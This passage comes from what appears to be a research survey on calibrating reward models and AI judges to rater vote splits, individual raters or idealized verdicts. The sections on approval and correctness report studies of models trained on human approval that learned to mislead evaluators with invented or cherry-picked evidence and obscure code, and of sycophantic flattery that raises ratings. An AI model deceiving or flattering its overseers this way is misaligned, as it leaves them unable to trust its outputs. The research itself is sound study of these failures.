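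On ChaosNLI, a larger RoBERTa model had an ECE of 27.8% against individual annotators. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced this to 10.6%, and fitting it to the full label shares reduced it to 3.2%. Fitting it to one randomly chosen label per item worked equally well, at 2.8%, as expected because log loss is linear in the label shares. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels gave 11.6%, slightly worse than the temperature fitted to the same labels, which suggests that the remaining error comes from using majority labels.

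These gains are weak evidence that a model can identify the contested items. Tao and colleagues also reached 4.2% without any annotator data, by mixing every majority label with the same small amount of uniform uncertainty, which carries no information about which items divide people. The Brier score, which depends on telling items apart, improved only from 0.537 with majority labels to 0.520 with the full label shares. To match the split on each item, a model has to learn what makes people disagree, and adjusting its overall confidence afterwards doesn't provide that information.

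### Training on vote shares and on single votes

Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on fixed numerical representations of texts and images from existing models, once with the full vote shares (soft labels) and once with the majority label from the same votes, keeping everything else the same. Soft labels reduced the divergence between predictions and the human distribution on all three datasets, by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on a set of texts rated for politeness and 32% on a set of photographs chosen to include many ambiguous ones. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but in its table only the photographs reach that figure.) Accuracy against majority labels rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change measurably on the other two.

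The classifiers still identified contested items poorly. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the spread of a model's prediction and the spread of the human labels rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which left most of the variation unexplained. A small classifier on fixed representations may lack the capacity to do better.

Training a whole language model had a much larger effect. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a seven-billion-parameter model. The model wrote out a probability for each label and received a higher reward the closer these probabilities came to the annotators' shares. The researchers measured closeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On ChaosNLI, the distance was 0.375 before this training. Rewarding the model for putting its probability on the majority label raised accuracy from 60% to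 70% but also increased the distance to 0.477. Rewarding it for matching the shares cut the distance to 0.192 and raised accuracy to 74%.

The full method, which also multiplies each reward by how much annotators disagreed on the item, reached 0.181 and 77%. It isn't clear why that factor should help, because the training algorithm rescales each item's rewards by their standard deviation, which mostly cancels any multiplier that is constant within the item. The large improvement came from changing the target. Gains were smaller in recognizing emotions in recorded speech, where each clip had only 5 to 12 annotations and the distance fell from 0.580 with majority labels to 0.544.

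Averaging numerical ratings also hides disagreement. Four raters who give a response 1, 1, 5 and 5 produce the same average as four who all give it 3. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* reports that training on the whole distribution of ratings, instead of their average or a yes/no version, brings predictions closer to human judgments in several subjective tasks and leaves less to fix with later corrections such as temperature scaling.

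Li and colleagues applied the idea to AI judges that compare two responses. For data with several votes per comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the judge to write the observed vote share as a number. For data with a single vote per comparison, they used reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes a probability p and receives a reward based on the vote y. In the Brier version, the reward is 1 − (p − y)², or zero if the output contains no readable probability. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the judge can learn the split without seeing two votes on the same comparison.

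The researchers gave each method 50,000 labels. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 comparisons with one label each. They measured the squared distance between each method's predictions and the share of ten votes on about 1,000 new comparisons.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.116 | 0.178 |
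| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Ten labels each, supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| One label each, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| One label each, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many comparisons with one vote each than on fewer comparisons with ten, because the judge is trained on a greater variety of requests. Their result only partly supports this. The two arms differ in training method as well as in how they spread the labels, and with the log reward the advantage of single votes is small for Gemma and reversed for Qwen. For Gemma, temperature scaling alone came closer to the vote shares than supervised fine-tuning did, and had the lowest ECE of any method. A cleaner test would use the same Brier reward to train on both sets of labels.

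The votes behind both the training labels and the test scores came from a Google language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) given random personas, not from people. The table therefore shows that a judge can learn the distribution of verdicts that another language model produces when it plays different characters. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three human experts. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73% of them, ahead of the 66% reported for GPT-4. That test measured only agreement with the majority, so whether these judges match human splits remains untested.

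*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that machine-made splits can stand in for human ones. The study used images of handwritten digits and artificial images made by blending two digits, whose label distributions came from an image classifier. For each digit from 0 to 9, 480 recruits said whether the image showed it, with "unsure" as an option, giving about six responses per image. The most common human answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the artificial ones. Models trained on the classifier's distributions learned them easily but did not reproduce human uncertainty. Blended digits are very different from chatbot answers, and a language model with personas may imitate people better than an image classifier does. But Li's data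 could be checked the same way, by collecting human votes on a sample of the items.

The digit study also addresses a weakness in earlier work on human soft labels. Collecting more votes changes some majority labels, usually for the better, so an apparent benefit of soft labels may come from corrected mistakes. Pavlovic and colleagues controlled for this by training some models on the new majority labels and others on the full human distributions, which favour the same digit for each image. Soft labels still improved accuracy modestly, but they helped more with matching human uncertainty on difficult images and making results more consistent across training runs. Singh's and Wu's experiments also used the same votes for both kinds of label, so label correction can't explain the gains on ChaosNLI.

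### Representing the split with more than one score

An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can also train on soft labels, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *ResponseRank* tried two kinds of soft label, including the average vote, and concluded that soft labels are difficult to use effectively. Even when training succeeds, a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A 55/45 split gives a score difference of 0.2 whether everybody finds the responses nearly equal or two groups strongly prefer opposite responses, so reinforcement learning treats the two cases alike.

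Fang and colleagues give each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much its value varies. The probability that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Votes alone can't determine these quantities. A lead of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2 gives a 69% split, and so does a lead of 10 with a combined standard deviation of 20. To fix the scale, the researchers add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. They prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both r and s, and report better reward models on four datasets. In their experiments, other reward models or AI judges supplied the coarse labels, so the added information about disagreement depends partly on those models.

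*Pairwise calibration*, the criterion in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, applies to a set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. As before, the set's preference probability is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

f(x) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (f(x) − π(x))² is at most ε. Despite its name, the criterion requires an approximate per-item match.

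A set that included every rater's reward function would match the split perfectly but would be enormous. A much smaller set can come close. If we draw k raters at random and weight their reward functions equally, the share of them who prefer A on any comparison has a variance of π(1 − π)/k, where π is the share of all raters who prefer A. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so the expected squared error is no more than ε once k reaches 1/(4ε), and at least one set of that size must do as well as the average. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, however large the population is. This proves that such a set exists but doesn't help a developer find one, because nobody observes the raters' complete reward functions.

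Finding an exact match is hard even when there is only one prompt, with m possible responses, and the developer knows the exact split for every pair. A set of roughly m² functions can match these splits exactly, but no algorithm can find such a set in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is because a polynomial-time algorithm could also determine whether some population of consistent rankers could produce a given table of splits. That would be enough to solve NP-hard problems, such as finding the smallest number of comparisons to discard so that the rest contain no cycles.

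The researchers build the set one function at a time. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, adjust all the weights, and repeat. They trained up to eight versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of four datasets. In three of these, people had compared responses, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the "raters" were ten reward models. Gains levelled off at about six functions. The experiment does not establish whether a set improves on ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities.

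A set of reward functions has uses that a single probability doesn't. A developer can train one language model on each function, then show users a range of answers, let them choose the version that suits them, or sample a version in proportion to its weight. When the functions ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed. Some functions could also reflect views that nearly everyone rejects, so the paper proves that removing functions that disagree with the population too often worsens calibration by only a bounded amount. The bound is loose when disagreement is common. If even the best single function contradicts a quarter of all votes, the theorem can't guarantee a squared error below 0.11 for any threshold that removes any functions.

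### Whose split, and how many votes

The meaning of a match to the split depends on which population is measured. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose the first option. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Checking smaller groups would expose the error, but each further division leaves fewer people per group for estimating the split.

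Baan and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one distribution for all annotators is a simplification, and note that even a single round of labelling may mix subpopulations that the overall shares don't represent. Defenders can fairly answer that a majority label depends on the population just as much and makes the dependence harder to see. Still, stating which population the split describes doesn't show that that population is the right one to match. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between matching how often a population gives each answer, covering the range of reasonable views, and following a perspective the user has specified. A system could do well at any one of these and badly at the others. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* itself advises against mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

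The second objection is that estimating the split accurately takes many raters per item, which is expensive. If the true split is 0.7, the share among four raters is typically off by 23 percentage points, among ten by 14, and among a hundred by 5. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how best to divide a labelling budget between items and raters when testing for differences between models. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number of raters per item for one metric rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. On a dataset about toxic language, it rose from 9 to 20. Most preference datasets have only one to five raters per item.

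Training depends much less on repeated labels than evaluation does. Tao's single-label temperatures and Li's single-vote rewards are both meant to match the split without them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. Evaluation does need repeated votes, so Baan and colleagues ask for multiple labels on at least a small test set. That seems a reasonable expense for developers who already pay for tens of thousands of comparisons.

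Developers could also collect the extra labels on items where people are likely to disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicts the variance of ratings from the item alone, and its predictions correlate moderately with the observed variance. Variance was harder to predict for items that divide raters into opposing camps, and models often underestimated how divided the raters were. A labelling plan based on such predictions would save money on items that raters agree on but would miss some of the most contested ones.

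### When the raters share a mistake

A model can match the split perfectly and still reproduce the raters' errors, as with the untested dead link in response A. Baan and colleagues cite the careful procedures behind ChaosNLI as a reason not to dismiss its disagreement as noise. Those procedures guard against careless annotators but don't prevent mistakes that careful annotators share.

In practice, raters are likely to favour flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to prefer responses that agree with the user's stated opinion. A model that matches their split will assign a high probability to the agreeing response, as it should under this target. But the split alone doesn't determine whether training will make the assistant more sycophantic. The paper proves that raters can prefer the agreeing response in nearly every pairing with a disagreeing one even though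 agreeing responses have a lower learned reward on average. Suppose the reward is 0 for every disagreeing response, 5 for 95% of agreeing responses, and −100 for the remaining 5%. Raters then prefer the agreeing response about 94% of the time, but the average reward for agreeing responses is −0.25.

Supporters of matching the split usually limit the claim to subjective or ambiguous questions. For questions with one right answer, Li and colleagues assume that the distribution of preferences collapses to a single point. That holds only if the raters know the answer. If 60% of them accept a faulty proof, the population split is 0.6 in its favour. Li and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, which has verifiable answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and report that learning the split did not harm performance. Their Gemma judge scored 46.6% overall, between Gemini 1.5 Pro at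 44.6% and GPT-4o at 50.9%. The comparison omits the same Gemma model before training, so it doesn't show whether training changed the model's ability to find the right answer.

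## The case for predicting one rater's vote

A developer can record one rater's vote but can only estimate the population split, because no developer asks everyone. If a reward model gives response A a 0.7 probability of being preferred and an eleventh rater then compares the two answers about the parking fine, the developer can score the forecast against that rater's choice. The forecast can be about a random member of the population or a particular person.

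### A random rater

Developers who train on one label per comparison and test on held-out labels of the same kind are already predicting the vote of a random rater. The best forecast of that vote is the split among raters, so the ideal prediction is the same whether the target is the vote or the split. Developers can check calibration to votes with the data they have, because it needs only one vote per comparison. They can therefore spend their budget on a wide range of prompts. Bai and colleagues gathered about 160,000 comparisons with one vote each. At ten votes per comparison, the same number of votes would have covered about 16,000.

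The Anthropic researchers drew their calibration curve from such votes, and workers chose the higher-scored response about as often as the difference in scores predicted. The researchers held back 35% of their data for this test instead of the usual 5%, which gave them more comparisons at each point of the curve.

They warned that rewards work as forecasts only within the tested range of scores, and another of their experiments shows why that limit matters. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of these models to train a language model. Scores from both reward models rose by similar amounts over roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other.

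The curve also leaves out the pairs with the weakest preferences, which the researchers had dropped. Choices on those pairs were probably closer to even, and the same leads might have looked overconfident there. Because the curve pools all the workers' votes, it could fit them as a group without fitting any one of them.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for both raters

Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.7.

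| | Comparisons | Stated probability | Chose the higher-scored response | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.70 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 100 | 0.70 | 55 | 0.55 |
| Both | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 0.70 |

The combined result lies exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, but the model is underconfident by 15 percentage points for Ana and overconfident by 15 for Ben. An analyst who doesn't record which rater cast each vote won't see either error.

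The Brier score shows what the missing information is worth. Assume for simplicity that Ana's probability is 0.85 and Ben's is 0.55 on every one of these comparisons. Forecasting 0.7 for both gives an expected score of 0.21. Forecasting 0.85 for Ana and 0.55 for Ben gives 0.1275 and 0.2475, an average of 0.1875. In general, if π_h is the probability that person h chooses A, then

π(1 − π) = E[π_h(1 − π_h)] + Var(π_h),

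where the average and the variance run over people. Here that is 0.21 = 0.1875 + 0.0225. The variance of a single vote is therefore irreducible only for a model that doesn't know who is voting.

One explanation for the gap is that Ana follows differences in quality more consistently than Ben does. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model this by giving all raters the same rewards but letting a scale s vary with information about the rater:

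P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (r_A − r_B)).

A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a lead of 0.85. With the same lead, a scale of 2.05 produces Ana's 85% and a scale of 0.24 produces Ben's 55%. In this model, the scale s represents rationality or expertise, so Ben's low value marks him as a poor judge. But Ben may have a different taste. If he always picks the shorter response, and the shorter response has the higher score in 55 of his 100 comparisons, his votes are perfectly predictable from length. Changing his scale would fix the average, but to predict his individual votes a model would have to learn that he likes short responses.

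### Learning how a particular person votes

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made an early case for predicting each rater's judgment individually. They argue that knowing 60% of raters will call a comment toxic doesn't tell a moderator who objects or why. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Like a film recommender, their model predicts the rating a particular person would give, by combining numerical representations of the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups.

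On comments that no annotator had rated in training, a standard model that ignores who is rating missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version that knew only the annotators' groups missed by 0.81, and the full model, which also knew the individual annotator, missed by 0.61, so about two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individual. The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model. These results show that individual raters are predictable, but they measure errors in predicted ratings rather than in probabilities, so they don't show that the forecasts are calibrated.

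Individual predictions also let a developer choose whose votes count after collecting the data. In jury learning, the developer specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury. The system draws many matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each, and returns the median verdict. When content moderators specified their own juries, the results differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. A developer can average individual predictions into a split for any population the data covers, but can't recover the individual predictions from a split.

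Predicting each rater's vote doesn't always give a better estimate of how the votes split. Gordon and colleagues predicted the average rating of ten known annotators with an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard model. But in a shared task on disagreement, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, gave a language model a separate output for each annotator, and it predicted the label shares worse than a single-output version on all four datasets. Sparse data is a likely reason. Three of the datasets had fewer than 2,500 training items. The fourth had more than 800 annotators, and 91% of them were missing from at least one of the training, development and test portions.

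A model can also predict a rater's votes from a written description of that rater, without a separate output for each person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short "value profile", which might mention a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers tested this on raters who were not in the training data. On the four larger datasets, predictions improved most when the second model was given the past ratings themselves, and profiles kept more than 70% of that improvement. Demographics helped little, except in a survey of US opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

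The second model's probabilities were well calibrated for these new raters. But models given other kinds of information about the rater were similarly well calibrated, so log loss, rather than calibration, showed which description was most useful. The results for chatbot preferences were much noisier because that dataset had only about 8,000 ratings.

### Correcting reward scores for each rater

A developer can also keep a shared reward model and adjust its scores for each person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this with PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole scale and others only part of it, and some start from a higher baseline. For each rater j, the method fits a straight line from the reward r to the rater's own score:

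score = α_j × r + β_j.

The slope α_j measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to reward, and the offset β_j is the baseline. A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's estimates towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average offset is 50, the estimate from one rater's own ratings is 70, and τ² is 100. If V is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the corrected offset is 55. With twelve times as many ratings, V falls to 25, so the weight rises to 0.8 and the corrected offset to 66.

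The next table gives the typical error (root mean square) in predicting held-out scores from 1,394 raters.

| Correction | Error on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The full method reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. When Raj fitted the lines to each rater's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the error still fell by 7.55%. Demographics couldn't replace the individual rating histories. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the correction, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

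The evidence is weaker for preference probabilities. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. A rater's offset cancels in the difference between their scores for A and B, so only the slope can change their preference probability. The slope plays the same role as the scale in the example of Ana and Ben. A positive slope can't change which response the model favours, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the personal correction.

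Log loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7%, but the gain came from a minority of raters, and the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the cancellation. On MultiPref, whose raters gave ordered preferences instead of scores from 0 to 100, the method reduced error by only 0.47%, although a formula that had worked on four other datasets predicted a reduction of 18%.

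### Calibration within value groups

A developer can require calibration within groups, a middle ground between calibration across the whole population and calibration for each individual. This condition, known as multicalibration, is E[Y | f = p, group c] = p for every probability p and every group c. If Ana and Ben each stood for a group, the model that gives 0.7 to both would fail it.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, apply this to groups of judgments that express similar values, using several datasets that include Anthropic's comparisons. For Anthropic's comparisons, the groups come from existing labels that link each comparison to broad human values. Their reward model learns a numerical representation and a temperature for each group, and the temperature divides the difference between two scores. To test calibration within a group, they sort predictions into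 ten bins and fit a line to the observed frequencies. The ideal line has a slope of 1 and no constant error. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence.

On Anthropic's comparisons, a baseline without value groups had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between groups, while the new method averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%, so the main gain was more reliable probabilities within each group. The baseline did much worse on a dataset of moral judgments sorted by ten universal values, where its average slope was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the new method.

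These results don't show that the model could forecast how people with different values would judge the same two responses. Anthropic's data has one vote per comparison, so nobody with other values judged the same pair. In some of the other tests, the researchers assigned a judgment to a group by reading the rater's written reason for it, which may reveal the vote. Calibration also depends on which groups the developer considers. A model trained on groups the researchers formed from written reasons was well calibrated for the common values in the list of ten but not the rare ones.

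### Objections to personal predictions

People don't always agree with themselves. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), an annotator who relabelled news topics scored 0.80 for agreement with their own earlier labels, where 1 is perfect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), repeated ratings never moved by more than one point out of five. The target for a named person therefore has to be a probability too. A forecast of 0.85 for Ana may mean that she would choose the same response in 85% of repeated readings. Such inconsistency limits how accurate a forecast can be but doesn't make it meaningless. With only one vote per comparison, however, we can't tell whether a rater wavers or the model has missed their reasons.

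New raters have no past ratings to fit a personal correction to, so Raj recommends using the shared correction until a person has given five ratings. With about three, the personal correction made predictions worse. When each person's line was fitted separately, without being pulled towards the average, it took 20 ratings just to match the shared line. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a user's rewards from a reference set of that user's past comparisons. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, represents each person as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, so only a few weights have to be estimated for a new rater. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

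All these methods use information from other people, and Gordon and colleagues warn that relying on it too much can erase an unusual point of view. Raj's correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is a particular problem if they come from groups the dataset already underrepresents.

Serving each person's taste can also reinforce it. If a user tends to choose flattering answers, an assistant rewarded according to an accurate forecast of that user's votes learns to flatter them. Freedman raises a similar concern about whole societies, arguing that an AI system built in 1956 around its makers' values and still in wide use would now hold back moral change. Freedman proposes periodically collecting new votes and fitting new weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. The demonstration used simulated annotators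 from different centuries, so it doesn't show how well this method would track real people's changing values. Researchers also can't tell from new votes whether people changed their minds on reflection or because the assistant influenced them.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and edit their own value profiles, partly because some won't want a system to infer their values. The user who keeps choosing flattery could then tell the system to stop providing it. But the edited profile would predict what the user would endorse on reflection, which is closer to an idealized verdict, instead of how the user would actually vote.

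## The case for an idealized verdict

A user who edits a value profile to stop an assistant from flattering them wants it to follow a better judgment than their own next vote. An overseer who asks whether an answer is correct or harmful wants the same. Votes can't settle whether an answer is correct or harmful, because raters can agree and be wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 90 students 30 deliberately hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Average accuracy was 47%, and on one question only 19% of the students chose the right answer. A model that matched this split would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.81, and asking more students would only make that figure more precise.

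### What makes a judge ideal

"Idealized verdict" can mean three things. One is a hidden correct label that raters report with some error, as in the methods of Dawid and Skene and of Balasubramanian and colleagues. On this view the raters need no extra time or knowledge, because the analyst corrects for their errors afterwards.

Another idealized verdict is the judgment of experts with time, tools and evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call this the oracle reward, meaning what developers truly want a model to achieve. They note that obtaining it usually requires experts working without a time limit, sometimes several per item, which costs too much for training at scale.

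An idealized verdict can also be what people would endorse after reflection, an idea that comes from moral philosophy. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) explains moral claims in terms of how an observer would react if they knew all the non-moral facts, could imagine them vividly, and were impartial, dispassionate and consistent. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI with coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those wishes agreed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that people's direct answers to questions about their values are often unreliable, and proposed experiments to test procedures, such as debates in front of a human judge, that might lead to the answers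 people would give after careful thought.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment research shouldn't treat preferences as basic. They would hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. An ideal judge of legal advice would then ask whether the advice is sound, regardless of what clients prefer.

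These ideas can lead to different verdicts on the parking-fine question. If seven of ten raters prefer response A and they err independently, the hidden-label calculation favours A. A lawyer who finds that a link in A is dead may favour B. The user may, on reflection, care most about sending a letter that evening and prefer whichever response makes this easier.

### When approval and correctness come apart

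Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on human approval, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

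The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used either a reward model fitted to human ratings of similar arguments or a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

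| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, worse than chance. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The base models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems.

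A persuasive argument can raise approval without this kind of training. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers in one of five formats and received a small payment for each correct judgment. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's reported precision, recall and accuracy.

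| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but the table supports a weaker claim. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, so it gave people some information. Only showing arguments both for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and with 25 people per format, even that difference is uncertain. In most formats, though, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they had studied these subjects at school and had money at stake.

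Experience doesn't correct such mistakes unless people find out the right answers. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading participants. In an ordinary preference comparison, raters aren't shown the right answer afterward.

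Flattery also raises ratings directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering responses 9% higher and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using the model again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the version told to flatter strongly. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strong-flattery version 4.47. Accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks, and the instructions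 changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers.

Raters reward flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell when responses became openly sycophantic. In Naveed and Fain's study, the flattering versions did no better with users than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. Raters may penalize flattery they notice but reward milder flattery, which would make the error harder to find in their votes.

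Length can mislead raters too. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a model learned to write longer, lower-quality answers when trained on a reward model fitted to StackExchange upvotes.

The shared errors that Kohli found among AI judges also appear in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the survey sampling formula used earlier, they are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20. Asking judges to reason more doesn't necessarily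 help. When Kohli had nine judges reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

### What a probability means when the answer is fixed

If an answer is simply correct or incorrect, V is 0 or 1 for that item, however much the raters disagree. A probability of 0.7 then expresses the model's uncertainty about V, not a division among people. A model with all the relevant information would output only 0 or 1.

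Suppose response A ends with a link in each of 100 comparisons, and A is better if the link works and worse if it doesn't. 70 of the links work. A model that can't open links gives A a probability of 0.7 every time. It is calibrated to V, with a Brier score of 0.21. A model that opens each link gives A a probability of 1 when the link works and 0 when it doesn't. It is also calibrated, but its Brier score is 0. Now suppose that raters never click on links and split 70/30 on every comparison. A forecast of their votes can't score better than 0.21 on average, and a model meant to predict the split should give 0.7 whether or not the link works.

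If an overseer accepts 1,000 answers that a model calibrated to V has given a 0.95 probability of being correct, about 50 of them will be wrong. If the model is calibrated to votes on correctness instead, and one rater checks each answer, the overseer can expect about 50 raters to object, but the number of wrong answers could be much larger or smaller.

### Testing against stand-ins for the verdict

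Researchers test calibration to V on tasks with checkable answers or against panels of experts. The result depends heavily on how thorough the check is. In Wen's programming task, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with passing the two simplest tests and only 0.49 with passing all of them. A developer who used the two tests as a stand-in for V would mostly be measuring what the evaluators were likely to approve. Even the full set can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for.

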